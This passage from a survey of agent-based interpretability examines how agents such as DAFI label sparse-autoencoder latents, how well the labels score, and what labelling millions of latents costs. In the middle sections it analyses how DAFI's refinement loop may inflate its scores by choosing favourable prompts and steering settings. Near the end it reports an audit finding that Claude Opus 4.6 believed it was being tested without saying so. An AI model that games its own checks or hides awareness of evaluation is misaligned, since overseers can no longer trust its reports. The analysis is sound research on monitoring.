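| Low Functional score | Rewrite the link, or steer at another position, strength or context to get more evidence |
| One score rises and another falls | Go back to the best earlier version and try a different kind of repair, or stop |

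The agent reruns only the steps that a repair affects. At the end, it returns the best complete version from any round. This protects against what sometimes happened with Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent, which found a correct label and then replaced it with a worse one.

The first label for one latent in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B failed every test because it mixed words for adding with words for supplements. After five rounds, the label covered words in several languages for adding or having been added, including "append" and "bolt on", and excluded "extra" and "supplementary". It then had an Input score of 1.0, an Output score of 0.93 and a Functional score of 5.

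DAFI can start from Neuronpedia's examples or search systematically for a first activating input with short-context token probing. This tool puts each of the model's roughly 256,000 vocabulary tokens into a very short template, such as "The" followed by the token, and lists those that activate the latent.

The agent can also change the template. For another latent in layer 18, a scan of the whole vocabulary with no context found no tokens that activated it, so a method limited to that template would have classed the latent as dead. The agent then put "Despite" in front of each token. In a random sample of 50,000 tokens, four activated the latent, and a full scan found 39, including "soundness", "flawless" and "reassurance". The latent seems to respond to good qualities that someone is about to discount.

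A third example shows how probing can mislead. Neuronpedia's 45 examples for one latent were mostly of the English word "the". Probing found much rarer triggers, such as "InThe" and the Italian "nella" and "nei" ("in the"), as well as related words in French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew. The most specific label, about such Italian words, had perfect Act and Bnd. But in ordinary text the latent apparently fires mostly on "the", which that label leaves out.

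### Results on 100 latents

No earlier method produces all three parts, so Liu and colleagues compared the input part with SAGE and the output part with Token Change, which labels a latent from the tokens it promotes on random prompts. They also gave the whole task to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The latents came from five layers of Gemma 2 2B.

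| Method | Latents | Input score | Output score | Functional score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 100 | 78.3% | – | – |
| Token Change | 100 | – | 27.8% | – |
| Claude Code, limited budget | 25 | 84.0% | 35.0% | 2.8 |
| Claude Code, no limit | 25 | 94.0% | 54.8% | 4.0 |
| DAFI | 100 | 91.4% | 66.7% | 4.0 |

For these averages, Liu and colleagues apply the Input formula to the mean Act and mean Bnd. SAGE's 84.6% and 72.8% give

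2 × 0.846 × 0.728 / (0.846 + 0.728) = 0.783

and DAFI's 91.6% and 91.2% give 0.914. So DAFI's biggest lead over SAGE is on near misses.

With no budget limit, Claude Code passed all three tests on 19 of its 25 latents and matched DAFI on everything except the Output score. With a limit based on DAFI's usage, it passed all three on two latents. A general agent can therefore do most of this work if it has the tools and the pass marks, and DAFI's clearest advantage is that it needs a smaller budget.

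### How much came from refinement

DAFI's first drafts had an Input score of 82.1% on the same 100 latents, 3.8 points above SAGE's finished labels. Refinement added the other 9.3 points of DAFI's lead.

The 3.8-point difference may be due to chance. The published averages are consistent with a test that used five prompts of each kind per latent, which would give a margin of error of at least 3.5 points. Even a tie would count against SAGE, since it ran many experiments on each latent and the drafts were written without any. The drafts scored slightly worse than SAGE on Act and better on Bnd, possibly because DAFI's prompt requires explicit exclusions.

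Refinement mattered more on the output side, as the results for a larger pool of 250 latents show:

| | First draft | After refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Bnd | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Output score | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| Functional score | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Passed all the tests | 8% | 80% |

The first drafts' Output score is close to Token Change's, so nearly all of DAFI's lead there appeared during refinement.

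These gains may be inflated, because the loop optimises the same scores that it reports. It revises whatever fails, stops when everything passes, and reports the scores of the version it selected. Suppose that a label's real Act and Bnd are both 0.7. With five prompts of each kind, the label has a 53% chance of getting at least four of the five right on each score taken separately, and a 28% chance of doing so on both. If the agent writes new prompts in each of three rounds, the same label has a 63% chance of passing at least once, which would give it reported scores of at least 0.8.

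The results show signs of this. Raising the pass mark for the Output score from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers the share of refined labels that pass all the tests only from 80.8% to 80.0%, but raising it to 0.6 lowers the share to 62.8%. Many refined labels must therefore score between 0.5 and 0.6, just above the mark at which the agent is allowed to stop. The first drafts show no such bunching, with 11.2%, 8.0% and 4.4% passing at the same three marks.

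On the output side, the agent can also change the evidence. If the Output score is low, the agent can steer on different prompts and then grade the label on the new token changes. Sometimes this is reasonable, since a badly chosen steering strength produces gibberish. But it also lets the agent search for an intervention that produces a tidy list of tokens. Token Change did not allow this. It also gathers its evidence on random text, while the Output score measures effects in texts that activate the latent.

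Unlike DAFI, SAGE and Token Change had no feedback from these tests. A fair comparison would score every method's final labels on new prompts and steering contexts written by a different model. Until someone does this, the 9.3-point gain is best read as an upper estimate of what refinement adds to an input label. Some of the gain is probably real, because the repairs for "adding" and "Despite" used measurements that the first drafts didn't have.

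### Skills that carry over to new latents

DAFI saves each successful revision as a case skill and turns patterns that recur across cases into general skills. Both kinds of skill are written notes that guide its later labels, choice of tools and steering settings.

To test the skills, Liu and colleagues let DAFI work through 120 latents and, after every 20, measured it on the same 50 held-out latents. The share that passed all the tests rose from 58% without skills to 92%, and the average number of rounds fell from 4.0 to 2.4. Most of the improvement came within the first 20 latents. With 50 held-out latents, the margin of error on the 34-point gain is about 16 points, so the agent clearly got better at passing the tests.

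It is less clear what the agent got better at. A skill could be a general insight about latents, such as checking whether a pattern extends to other languages, or a trick for passing, such as which steering prompts give the most coherent token lists. Most of the gain came from just 20 examples, which fits either explanation.

Skills learned on Gemma also helped on a different model. On 100 latents from *Qwen-Scope* dictionaries for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, they raised the Input score from 75.3% to 80.5%, the Output score from 41.7% to 49.0%, and the Functional score from 3.1 to 3.4. DAFI still did much worse than on Gemma. In layer 7, only 57% of the prompts that should have activated a latent did so with skills, and 54% without. In these TopK dictionaries, a latent can drop out when another slightly outranks it, so some of the failures may be due to the latents and not the labels.

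### A second judge and two human raters

DeepSeek-V4-Pro both writes the labels and judges them, and models can favour their own work. Liu and colleagues therefore had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rejudge the results for the 250 Gemma latents from the same evidence. The two models agreed on 87.1% of pass decisions for the Output score and 80.4% for the Functional score. Much of the agreement on the Functional score could be due to chance, because two judges who each passed 80% of labels at random would agree 68% of the time.

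Human ratings agreed more closely with the Functional score. Two raters who didn't know the scores judged how plausible the functional part was for 40 latents. Their ratings had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the score, and they agreed with 95.0% and 92.5% of its pass decisions. Both raters helped write the paper, though, and outside raters might have been stricter.

Both checks start from evidence the agent had already collected, so neither could reveal whether it had picked favourable prompts or steering settings.

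### Equivalent, Shift and Break

In the pool of 250, there were 215 latents with passing labels on both the input and output sides. Liu and colleagues sorted these by how the two meanings relate, using a language model and then reviewing the results themselves:

| Relation | Share | Activated by | Promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent: the same concept on both sides | 29.3% | Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" |
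| Shift: different concepts with a supported link | 63.7% | Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
| Break: no established link | 7.0% | "progress" and related forms | British English such as "whilst" and "enquiry" |

So 70.7% of these latents had different input and output meanings. Other shifts from input to output meaning include currency to "Somalia", "Iraqi" and "Mexican", and trucks to "freight" and "loading". A label that describes only the inputs would miss these effects, although a reader could guess some of them.

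The groups have no sharp boundaries. When the two raters classified latents themselves, they agreed only 70% of the time. One person could reasonably call tourism and holiday destinations a shift, and another could call them one concept at two levels of detail. In their earlier comparison, Gur-Arieh and colleagues judged 41% of label pairs similar, but they used different categories and only 100 latents. Both studies support the claim that the two sides often differ, but the exact share depends on what one counts as different.

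The Break group is probably the more uncertain one. A language model can connect almost any two lists of words, and DAFI keeps revising the link until a judge accepts it. One published shift goes from the word "alone" to "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel", with the explanation that isolation evokes negative feelings. A useful control would pair each latent's inputs with another latent's outputs and measure how often the judge accepts the link. Without this control, some accidental pairings may be counted as shifts.

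The functional part is still useful for finding latents like the one for "progress". Fifteen latents passed on both sides without passing all three tests, and the Break group also has 15 latents. If these are the same latents, the agent failed on them only because there was no connection to describe.

### Whether activations predict effects

Other work from 2026 also finds that a latent's activations are a poor guide to its effects. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a mathematical reason. Observed texts show how the model's output varies along the directions in which its activations naturally vary, but steering can push the activation in a new direction. Two models could behave identically on every observed text and respond in opposite ways to that push, so no statistic computed from those texts alone can determine the size or even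 the sign of steering's effect.

The missing information is in the model's gradient, which gives the slope of the output in every direction. If F is the output, H the activation and Δ the change that an intervention makes to it, the predicted effect is

average over prompts of Δ(H) · ∇F(H)

and one backward pass per prompt is enough to compute it. Guo and colleagues tested this prediction by removing single latents from GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. It had the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases with any effect. A prediction from the correlation between activation and output had the right sign in only 17% to 35%.

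The second range is below the 50% expected from a coin toss, partly because a prediction of zero counts as wrong. The correlation method often predicts zero because it uses only the last token, where many latents never fire. The gradient describes the effect of small changes, and it was very inaccurate for most latents when Guo and colleagues steered with five times a latent's maximum activation.

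This result concerns statistics, whereas a labelling model can also use its knowledge of language to guess that tourism leads to "Kauai". But the result supports the decision to measure effects directly, and an agent like DAFI might be able to use gradients to choose which interventions to run.

A single intervention may not be enough to describe a latent, either. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) varied the steering strength for latents whose top examples suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer", meaning output stating that the model is only an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of Qwen3-1.7B's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. At a fairly high strength, its answers instead read like those of a contemplative philosopher, and at twice that strength the disclaimers had disappeared. Suppressing a similar latent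 in Gemma 2 2B replaced the disclaimer with a collective "we".

The switch was clean on Gemma, but only a minority of the Qwen samples were fully coherent. A search through 50 Qwen latents found no further coherent switches. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen explain that Qwen's text is already degraded at the strengths that change its style, so the search doesn't show that such switches are rare. DAFI amplifies a latent to at most twice its maximum activation, on up to five prompts, so its output label could miss behaviour that appears only at other strengths or when the latent is suppressed.

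It could also miss effects that latents have together. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that suppressing any one of three Qwen latents did not harm the model's recipes or its instructions for changing a tyre. When they suppressed all three, the model kept the form of the instructions but filled them with placeholder words. An agent that steers one latent at a time would record no important effect for any of them.

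Some latents may have effects that a list of tokens can't describe. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) projected latents' decoder directions onto the vocabulary and found that the top tokens formed a coherent group for about a quarter of Gemma 2 latents. The rest might, for example, influence where later layers attend without promoting particular words.

DAFI found passing output labels for far more latents than that. The two results can be compatible, because Liu and Deng require the tokens to be similar in spelling as well as meaning, which would exclude a group like "cute" and "lovely". Their method also runs no text through the model, while DAFI measures effects in context. But the gap is large enough that some of DAFI's output labels may describe lists that aren't very coherent.

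A latent's effect can also depend on how its autoencoder was trained. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed latents that respond to a single word. Removal made the model less likely to produce the word in 178 of 208 combinations of model, dictionary and layer. In the Llama Scope dictionaries, however, the word nearly always returned close to its earlier rank, which suggests that other latents compensated. Output labels that work for Gemma Scope may therefore be less informative for other dictionaries.

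### Choosing latents to steer with

If output labels are accurate, they should help someone choose latents for steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard test. It takes concepts from the existing labels of Gemma Scope latents and steers with each latent while the model answers ten instructions. A judge model then gives each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0. The test uses half of the instructions to choose the steering strength and the other half to compute the final score.

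In layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, sparse autoencoders scored only 0.19, compared with 0.60 for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, and 1.08 for prompting the model to include the concept. The labels may be part of the reason. If a latent is labeled "tourism" but steering with it makes the model write about Kauai, the judge may not give full marks for the concept.

Arad and colleagues proposed to filter out latents that steer badly. They take the 20 tokens that best match the latent's decoder direction, amplify the latent strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find which of the 20 the model now ranks highest. If that token has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V tokens, then

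output score = (1 − r/V) × p, minus the same quantity without steering

Despite its name, this measure differs from DAFI's Output score because it uses no written label. Keeping only latents that scored at least 0.1 gave steering scores of 0.55 in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and 0.47 in layer 31.

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, measured against the scores that Wu and colleagues published. Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered runs already scored 0.29 and 0.39, so the filter itself improved the scores by 86% and 21%.

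Liu and colleagues compared this filter with one based on DAFI, in which a language model reads a latent's three-part label and its scores, then judges whether the latent would steer well. They used 500 pairs of concepts and latents from layer 20 of the smaller Gemma 2 2B. For each filter, they plotted the average steering score against the share of latents kept and measured the area under the curve. DAFI's area was 30.5% larger than the other filter's and 23.2% larger than with no filter.

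Together, these figures imply that the rival filter did worse than no filter at all:

1.232 / 1.305 = 0.944

or about 6% worse. Liu and colleagues confirm in an appendix that they didn't see the gains that Arad and colleagues reported, but they don't treat this as a refutation. The two studies used different models, judges, instructions and rules for choosing the steering strength. The strength may matter most. In Gemma 2 2B, steering scores fell once the strength factor exceeded 2, and at 3 or more the model mostly repeated itself. The output score uses a factor of 10, so it may favour latents that cause repetition in the smaller model. Nobody has yet compared the two filters on the 9B model.

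The practical gain from DAFI's filter is also small. The unfiltered latents had an average steering score of 0.14 out of 2, so a 23% improvement raises it to about 0.17. The comparison doesn't show that choosing latents requires an agent, because it doesn't include a filter based on one-pass output labels, such as those from Token Change.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) got much better results on Gemma 2 9B without an agent. They matched latents to the topic tags people had given posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches that also passed a lenient version of the output-score filter. Steering with these latents worked almost as well as LoRA but less well than prompting. Their pipeline searches for the latents that best fit a known list of topics, which is easier than labelling any given latent.

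## The cost of labelling millions of latents

No agent from MAIA to DAFI has labelled a full dictionary. The largest run, InterpAgent's, covered 1,600 latents, about a tenth of the number in a common 16,384-latent dictionary. Cost is a serious obstacle for some agents and a minor one for others. InterpAgent's loop cost less than a cent per latent, while the agent that Parkhamchuk and Payne built in the SPAR programme cost up to $1.70.

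### From one latent to a million

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando give the cleanest comparison in *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents*, where they ran one-pass labelling and the agent loop on the same 26 latents with GPT-4o mini. One-pass labelling took one call and cost $0.0002 per latent, while the loop took 13 calls and cost $0.0061. Parkhamchuk and Payne report $0.39 to $1.70 per latent with Claude Haiku 4.5, and Oikarinen and colleagues paid $65 to $116 per 100 vision neurons to run MAIA. EleutherAI estimated in July 2024 that its one-pass pipeline could label 1.5 million GPT-2 latents for $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

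Liu and colleagues report token counts instead of dollar costs. The table converts these counts to dollars at $0.36 per million tokens, InterpAgent's average cost for GPT-4o mini.

| System | Tokens per latent | Reported cost per latent | Cost of a million latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, GPT-4o mini | 727 | $0.0002 | $200 |
| EleutherAI's pipeline, Llama 3.1 | – | $0.0009 | $870 |
| EleutherAI's pipeline, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | – | $0.0057 | $5,700 |
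| Token Change | 4,840 | – | $1,800 (estimate) |
| InterpAgent, GPT-4o mini | 16,867 | $0.0061 | $6,100 |
| DAFI | 758,000 | – | $270,000 (estimate) |
| SAGE | 796,000 | – | $290,000 (estimate) |
| SPAR agent, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60,000 to 350,000 in long runs | $0.39 to $1.70 | $390,000 to $1.7 million |
| MAIA, GPT-4o, vision neurons | – | $0.65 to $1.16 | $650,000 to $1.2 million |
| Claude Code, limited budget | 3.1 million | – | $1.1 million (estimate) |
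| Claude Code, no limit | 13.3 million | – | $4.8 million (estimate) |

The estimates are rough because DAFI and Claude Code actually ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and because output tokens cost more than input tokens, so the total depends on the mix. But DAFI needs about 157 times as many tokens as Token Change, which also steers the latent but follows a fixed procedure.

Labelling the roughly 12 million latents that were not dead in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would cost about $73,000 with InterpAgent's loop and between $4.7 million and $20 million with the SPAR agent. A large AI company could easily pay for InterpAgent's loop, but an academic group would struggle to pay for the SPAR agent on even one dictionary, and the open suites have a dictionary for every layer.

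InterpAgent also took longer, at 176 seconds per latent compared with 7.4 seconds for one pass. Labelling a million latents one at a time with InterpAgent would take 5.6 years, so finishing in a week would require about 290 copies running in parallel.

### Why the costs differ so much

Much of the difference comes from the price of the labelling model. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando project the cost of running InterpAgent's loop with five OpenAI models. Their projections range from $1.86 per thousand latents with GPT-4o mini to $124 with GPT-5.4, whose tokens cost 67 times as much.

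These projections are probably too low. The measured cost with GPT-4o mini was $6.10 per thousand latents, about 3.3 times the projection. The measured runs used 16,867 tokens per latent, while the projection was based on 13 calls of about 765 tokens, or 9,945 in total, which accounts for a factor of 1.7. The rest probably comes from a larger share of output tokens, which cost four times as much as input tokens. This price ratio is the same for all five models, so the same correction would apply to each. It would raise GPT-5.4's cost from $0.12 to about $0.41 per latent, or $410,000 per million.

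That makes InterpAgent about as expensive as the cheapest runs of the SPAR agent. The $6,100 figure is also less attractive than it looks because refined labels ranked first less often with GPT-4o mini than with the stronger models.

Long runs are expensive for another reason. Each time an agent takes a turn, the model usually has to read the whole conversation again. If every turn adds k tokens, then over n turns the model reads

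k + 2k + … + nk = k × n(n + 1)/2

tokens. A run of 100 turns that adds 1,000 tokens each time leaves a transcript of 100,000 tokens, but the model has read about 5 million. Claude Code seems to have worked this way. Without a limit, it averaged 194 turns and 13.3 million tokens per latent, or about 69,000 tokens per turn, far more than it could plausibly have written. Providers often charge less for text that a model has just read, which reduces the cost of rereading but doesn't remove it.

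If its cheapest runs were its shortest, the SPAR agent cost $5 to $6.50 per million tokens of transcript, 13 to 18 times InterpAgent's average. Claude Haiku 4.5 costs more than GPT-4o mini, but repeated reading probably also contributed.

A tight budget doesn't necessarily save money. Claude Code always completed its first round, so even with a limit it used four times as many tokens per latent as DAFI. With the limit, it used 77 million tokens on 25 latents, or 38.5 million for each of the two that passed all the tests. Without a limit, it used 17.5 million per success. DAFI used just under a million per success, assuming it passed on 80% of latents, as it did in the larger pool of 250.

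The studies also count different things. InterpAgent's 13 calls match one call for the first label plus three in each of four rounds: to write tests, criticise the label and revise it. But four of its seven metrics need a language model's judgement. Applying those four to all five labels would take at least 20 calls, unless one call covered several labels or metrics. The measured cost therefore probably leaves out the ranking that selects the final label.

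Scoring can easily cost more than labelling. Delphi writes a label in one call, but detection on Paulo and colleagues' 200 test passages, at five per call, takes another 40 calls. Most of the budget for a million labels with a reliable score for each would therefore go to scoring.

### Sharing a corpus scan

The costs above cover only the labelling model. Running text through the model under study costs extra, and the cost per latent depends on how many latents each run covers.

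For the Gemma 2 2B dictionaries, Neuronpedia ran 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens through the model, a total of 4,718,592 token positions. One such pass can record the activations of every latent in every layer. DAFI's short-context probing runs each vocabulary token in a short template. Its first scan covers 255,994 tokens, each after a start-of-text marker, for a total of 511,988 positions. The agent can then request further scans for a particular latent.

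Liu and colleagues calculate that probing one latent takes 594,730 positions on average, 87.4% fewer than the corpus pass. Dividing 4.72 million by 0.59 million suggests that probing stops being cheaper at about eight latents. But this charges every latent for the first scan, which they can all share. Only the follow-up scans add up, and these averaged 82,742 positions per latent:

positions for n latents = 511,988 + 82,742n

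This reaches the corpus pass's 4,718,592 positions at n = 50.8, so on average the corpus pass needs fewer positions than probing for 51 or more latents. For the full test of 100 latents, probing took 8.8 million positions, 86% more than the corpus pass.

The average comes from a very uneven distribution. Only five of the 100 latents, all in layer 18, needed follow-up scans, at about 1.65 million positions each. The compute needed for probing therefore depends mainly on how many such latents a set contains, and three are enough to make probing take more compute than the corpus pass. Nobody can be sure of that number in advance, although a set from the early layers might contain none.

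Sharing scans between latents could reduce this cost. A scan that puts "Despite" before every token runs the text through the whole model, so software could record the activations of every latent under investigation, not just the one that prompted the scan. Liu and colleagues suggest this but haven't built it.

Probing also gave slightly worse labels. DAFI's Input score was 88.5% when it started from one template, compared with 91.4% when it started from Neuronpedia's examples. The template was worse only for finding texts that activate the latent (84.8% against 91.6%), and was slightly better for excluding near misses (92.6% against 91.2%). Single tokens in a fixed template probably miss some of the contexts in which a latent normally fires.

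Neither kind of scan accounts for most of the computation in labelling a complete dictionary. The corpus pass requires a small model to process an average of 58 positions for each of the 81,920 latents in the five layers that Liu and colleagues studied, whereas DAFI's language model used 758,000 tokens per latent. Rare latents could narrow this gap somewhat, since a latent that activates on one token in a million would activate only about five times in the pass. A dictionary with many rare latents needs a much larger corpus, but the latents still share it.

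### Using agents only where labels fail

An agent is wasted on a latent that already has a good label. If a one-pass label and a quick test cost c, an agent costs a, and a share q of latents go to the agent, the average cost is

c + q × a

The saving depends on q. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence about q from a manual check of 200 random latents in a 262,000-latent dictionary for one layer of Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them, the top examples had no sufficiently coherent pattern. Of the other 45, Neuronpedia's label was accurate for 23 and inaccurate for 22.

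The 22 latents with a clear pattern and a wrong label, or 11%, are the most obvious candidates for an agent. Relabelling 11% of a million latents with the SPAR agent would cost $43,000 to $187,000. The 155 latents are harder to judge. An agent might explain some of them, as Maher and colleagues' agents did with conceptual parallelism, or it might run for a long time on a latent that has no simple meaning. Including them would raise q to 88.5% and the cost to between $345,000 and $1.5 million, only slightly less than running the agent on every latent.

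A quick test with five matching sentences and five near misses would be better at finding the right latents than detection with random negatives, which misses over-broad labels. Writing these sentences in two calls per latent would cost around $1,000 per million latents with GPT-4o mini, at InterpAgent's average of about $0.0005 per call.

Parkhamchuk and Payne chose among labelling strategies using token concentration, which requires only stored activations. However, their agent outscored Delphi only on the most concentrated latents, so low concentration may be a sign that a latent is difficult to label, but not that an agent can help.

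DAFI's records give another estimate of q. Refinement improved the weaker of the two input measures for 88 of 250 latents (35%), left it unchanged for 161 and lowered it for one. It improved the Output score for 174. Someone who needs only input labels could therefore skip refinement for nearly two-thirds of latents, but output labels would need it much more often. These figures come from the scores that DAFI optimises, so they may overstate how often refinement helps.

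DAFI already saves work by stopping once a label passes. It averaged 2.9 rounds per latent, finishing 145 of the 250 latents in at most two rounds and reaching the limit of ten on only eight. Its saved skills also cut token use on Qwen3 by 14.5%, from 434,000 to 371,000 per latent. Even with both savings, DAFI uses far more tokens than one-pass labelling.

### Labelling only what a search finds

Many uses require labels for only a few latents. FeatureFinder's search for five language families ended with 69 latents. Even at $1.70 each, an agent could label them all for $117. At this scale, researchers can choose an agent based on quality instead of price.

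The search has to work without good labels. A fully labelled dictionary would be most useful to someone who is checking a model for unexpected behaviour and may not know which groups of prompts FeatureFinder should compare.

One compromise is to use one-pass labels as a rough index and have an agent examine only the latents whose labels match a query. At the prices above, a million one-pass labels and 100 agent labels would cost about $370. But the agent can correct only the labels that the search returns. If a latent for harmful requests is labelled "formal English", a search for harm will miss it, and Meng and colleagues' hand check suggests that such errors could be common.

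### Training a model to read a latent's direction

Meng and colleagues try to avoid per-latent investigation altogether. They train a language model, which they call a verbalizer, to turn a latent's decoder direction into words. It sees no top examples and runs no tests. To label a latent:

1. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that ends with "The target concept is:".
2. At a chosen layer, software adds the latent's direction to the activations at the last four tokens of the prompt.
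3. The later layers process the altered activations, and the model completes the sentence in at most 15 tokens.

The second step is a form of steering:

h′ = h + α n̄ dᵢ/‖dᵢ‖

Here h is the activation at one of the four tokens, and n̄ is the average length of the activations there. Meng and colleagues set α to 0.2, so the added vector is a fifth as long as a typical activation. Agreement with existing labels hardly changed for α between 0.1 and 1, but at 0.01 it fell by more than half on two of the three test sets.

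Training paired directions with Neuronpedia labels and adjusted only the layers after the injection, so that the directions would keep their meaning. Many Neuronpedia labels are poor, so another model, Qwen3-30B, first filtered them. It kept a label only if the top examples were consistent and the label was specific and matched at least seven-eighths of those examples.

Meng and colleagues then tested the verbalizer on latents it had not seen in training. They again used Qwen3-30B as the judge, this time of whether each new label agreed with Neuronpedia's. The table gives the percentage of labels that agreed for layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B. The dictionary's training prioritises the low-numbered latents.

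| Training pairs | Usual filter | Strict filter | Strict filter, low-numbered latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 1,500 | 36.4 | 41.3 | 74.0 |
| 12,000 | 48.1 | 49.2 | 80.5 |
| 48,000 | 52.3 | 56.1 | 80.5 |
| 48,000, tested on a different dictionary for the same layer | 64.4 | 65.9 | 56.5 |

The verbalizer learned something general about directions, since after training on 1,500 examples it matched a third or more of the labels for new latents. It also worked on a dictionary of 65,000 latents without further training. When Meng and colleagues injected the directions for "love and enthusiasm" and "coffee and its contexts" together, the verbalizer wrote "love of coffee". Memorising labels for single latents would not easily explain this.

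Agreement was much lower for smaller models and later layers. With 12,000 training pairs and the usual filter, agreement in the earliest layer tested was 19.6% for the 1B model, 32.9% for the 4B model and 48.1% for the 27B model. In the latest layer tested, it was 3.9%, 11.2% and 24.5%. An injection near the end leaves few layers to turn the direction into words, but each layer also has a different dictionary, and some dictionaries may be harder to label.

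A small model can use the large verbalizer through an adapter, a linear map that Meng and colleagues train on the two models' activations for the same text. The adapter raised agreement for the 1B model from 17.6% to 18.2% with the usual filter, but lowered it for the 4B model from 37.6% to 32.8%.

Agreement with the reference label is a weak test of whether a new label is right. Meng and colleagues didn't run any text through the model to see whether the new labels predict activations. They also told the judge to accept a label that is broader or narrower than the reference, or strongly associated with it. The judge would probably accept "animals", "kittens" and "words for cats" as agreeing with one another, so the score can't detect the main faults that near-miss negatives expose. The filter also kept latents with inconsistent top examples out of the tests, so the results apply only to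 latents that one-pass labelling already handles fairly well.

The verbalizer can be right even when it disagrees with Neuronpedia's label. For one latent, Neuronpedia's label is "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the verbalizer wrote "forever", the word on which the latent consistently activates most. Meng and colleagues selected this example, so it doesn't show how often the verbalizer improves on its training labels.

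Most of those labels describe inputs, so the verbalizer has learned to predict inputs from a direction defined by its effect on the model. The verbalizer would have to write about business to score well on the latent that activates on business competition and promotes the concept of war.

This approach is attractive because each additional label needs few tokens and, once the training labels exist, no corpus scan. Meng and colleagues don't report a token count, but the prompt and answer together probably come to fewer than 100 tokens, compared with 727 for a one-pass label and 758,000 for DAFI.

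Agents could supply those training labels, as Meng and colleagues suggest but don't test. At the SPAR agent's prices, 1,500 labels would cost $585 to $2,550, and 12,000 would cost $4,680 to $20,400. The verbalizer could then label the rest of the dictionary, and labels that failed a quick test with near misses could go back to the agent. This is probably the most promising way to extend the benefit of experiments to millions of latents. It would work only if the verbalizer learned to be as precise as the agent as well as to use its vocabulary. The agent bases an exclusion such as "not lions" on measurements, and a model given only the latent's direction may be unable to recover it.

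### Describing activations without a dictionary

Another approach is to skip latents and translate a model's activation at a given token directly into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) does this with two copies of the model under study. One writes a description of the activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Both are trained together by reinforcement learning that rewards accurate reconstruction, so the method needs no labelled examples.

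Reconstruction provides a check that SAEVerbalizer lacks, because a description that omits important information should make the activation harder to recover. The description could still be false, since training doesn't explicitly reward faithfulness and the two copies could use wording that lets them reconstruct the activation but misleads a person. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions did become more informative during training. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed that someone was testing it but didn't say so, and the team checked the findings with independent methods.

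The work this method requires grows with the number of activations someone wants to read, not with the size of a dictionary, so it suits investigating a single conversation. It is less suited to finding a reusable direction for steering, because each description covers everything the model represents at that token.

Anthropic, which trained the 34-million-latent dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, has also shifted its priorities. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that its interpretability team long focused on fully understanding networks by decomposing them into interpretable components, but now gives more weight to safety work that could have an effect within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that more of the reasoning in more capable models is unwritten, so reading only their outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Lindsey argues that this makes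 it more urgent to improve and deploy monitoring that inspects activations directly.
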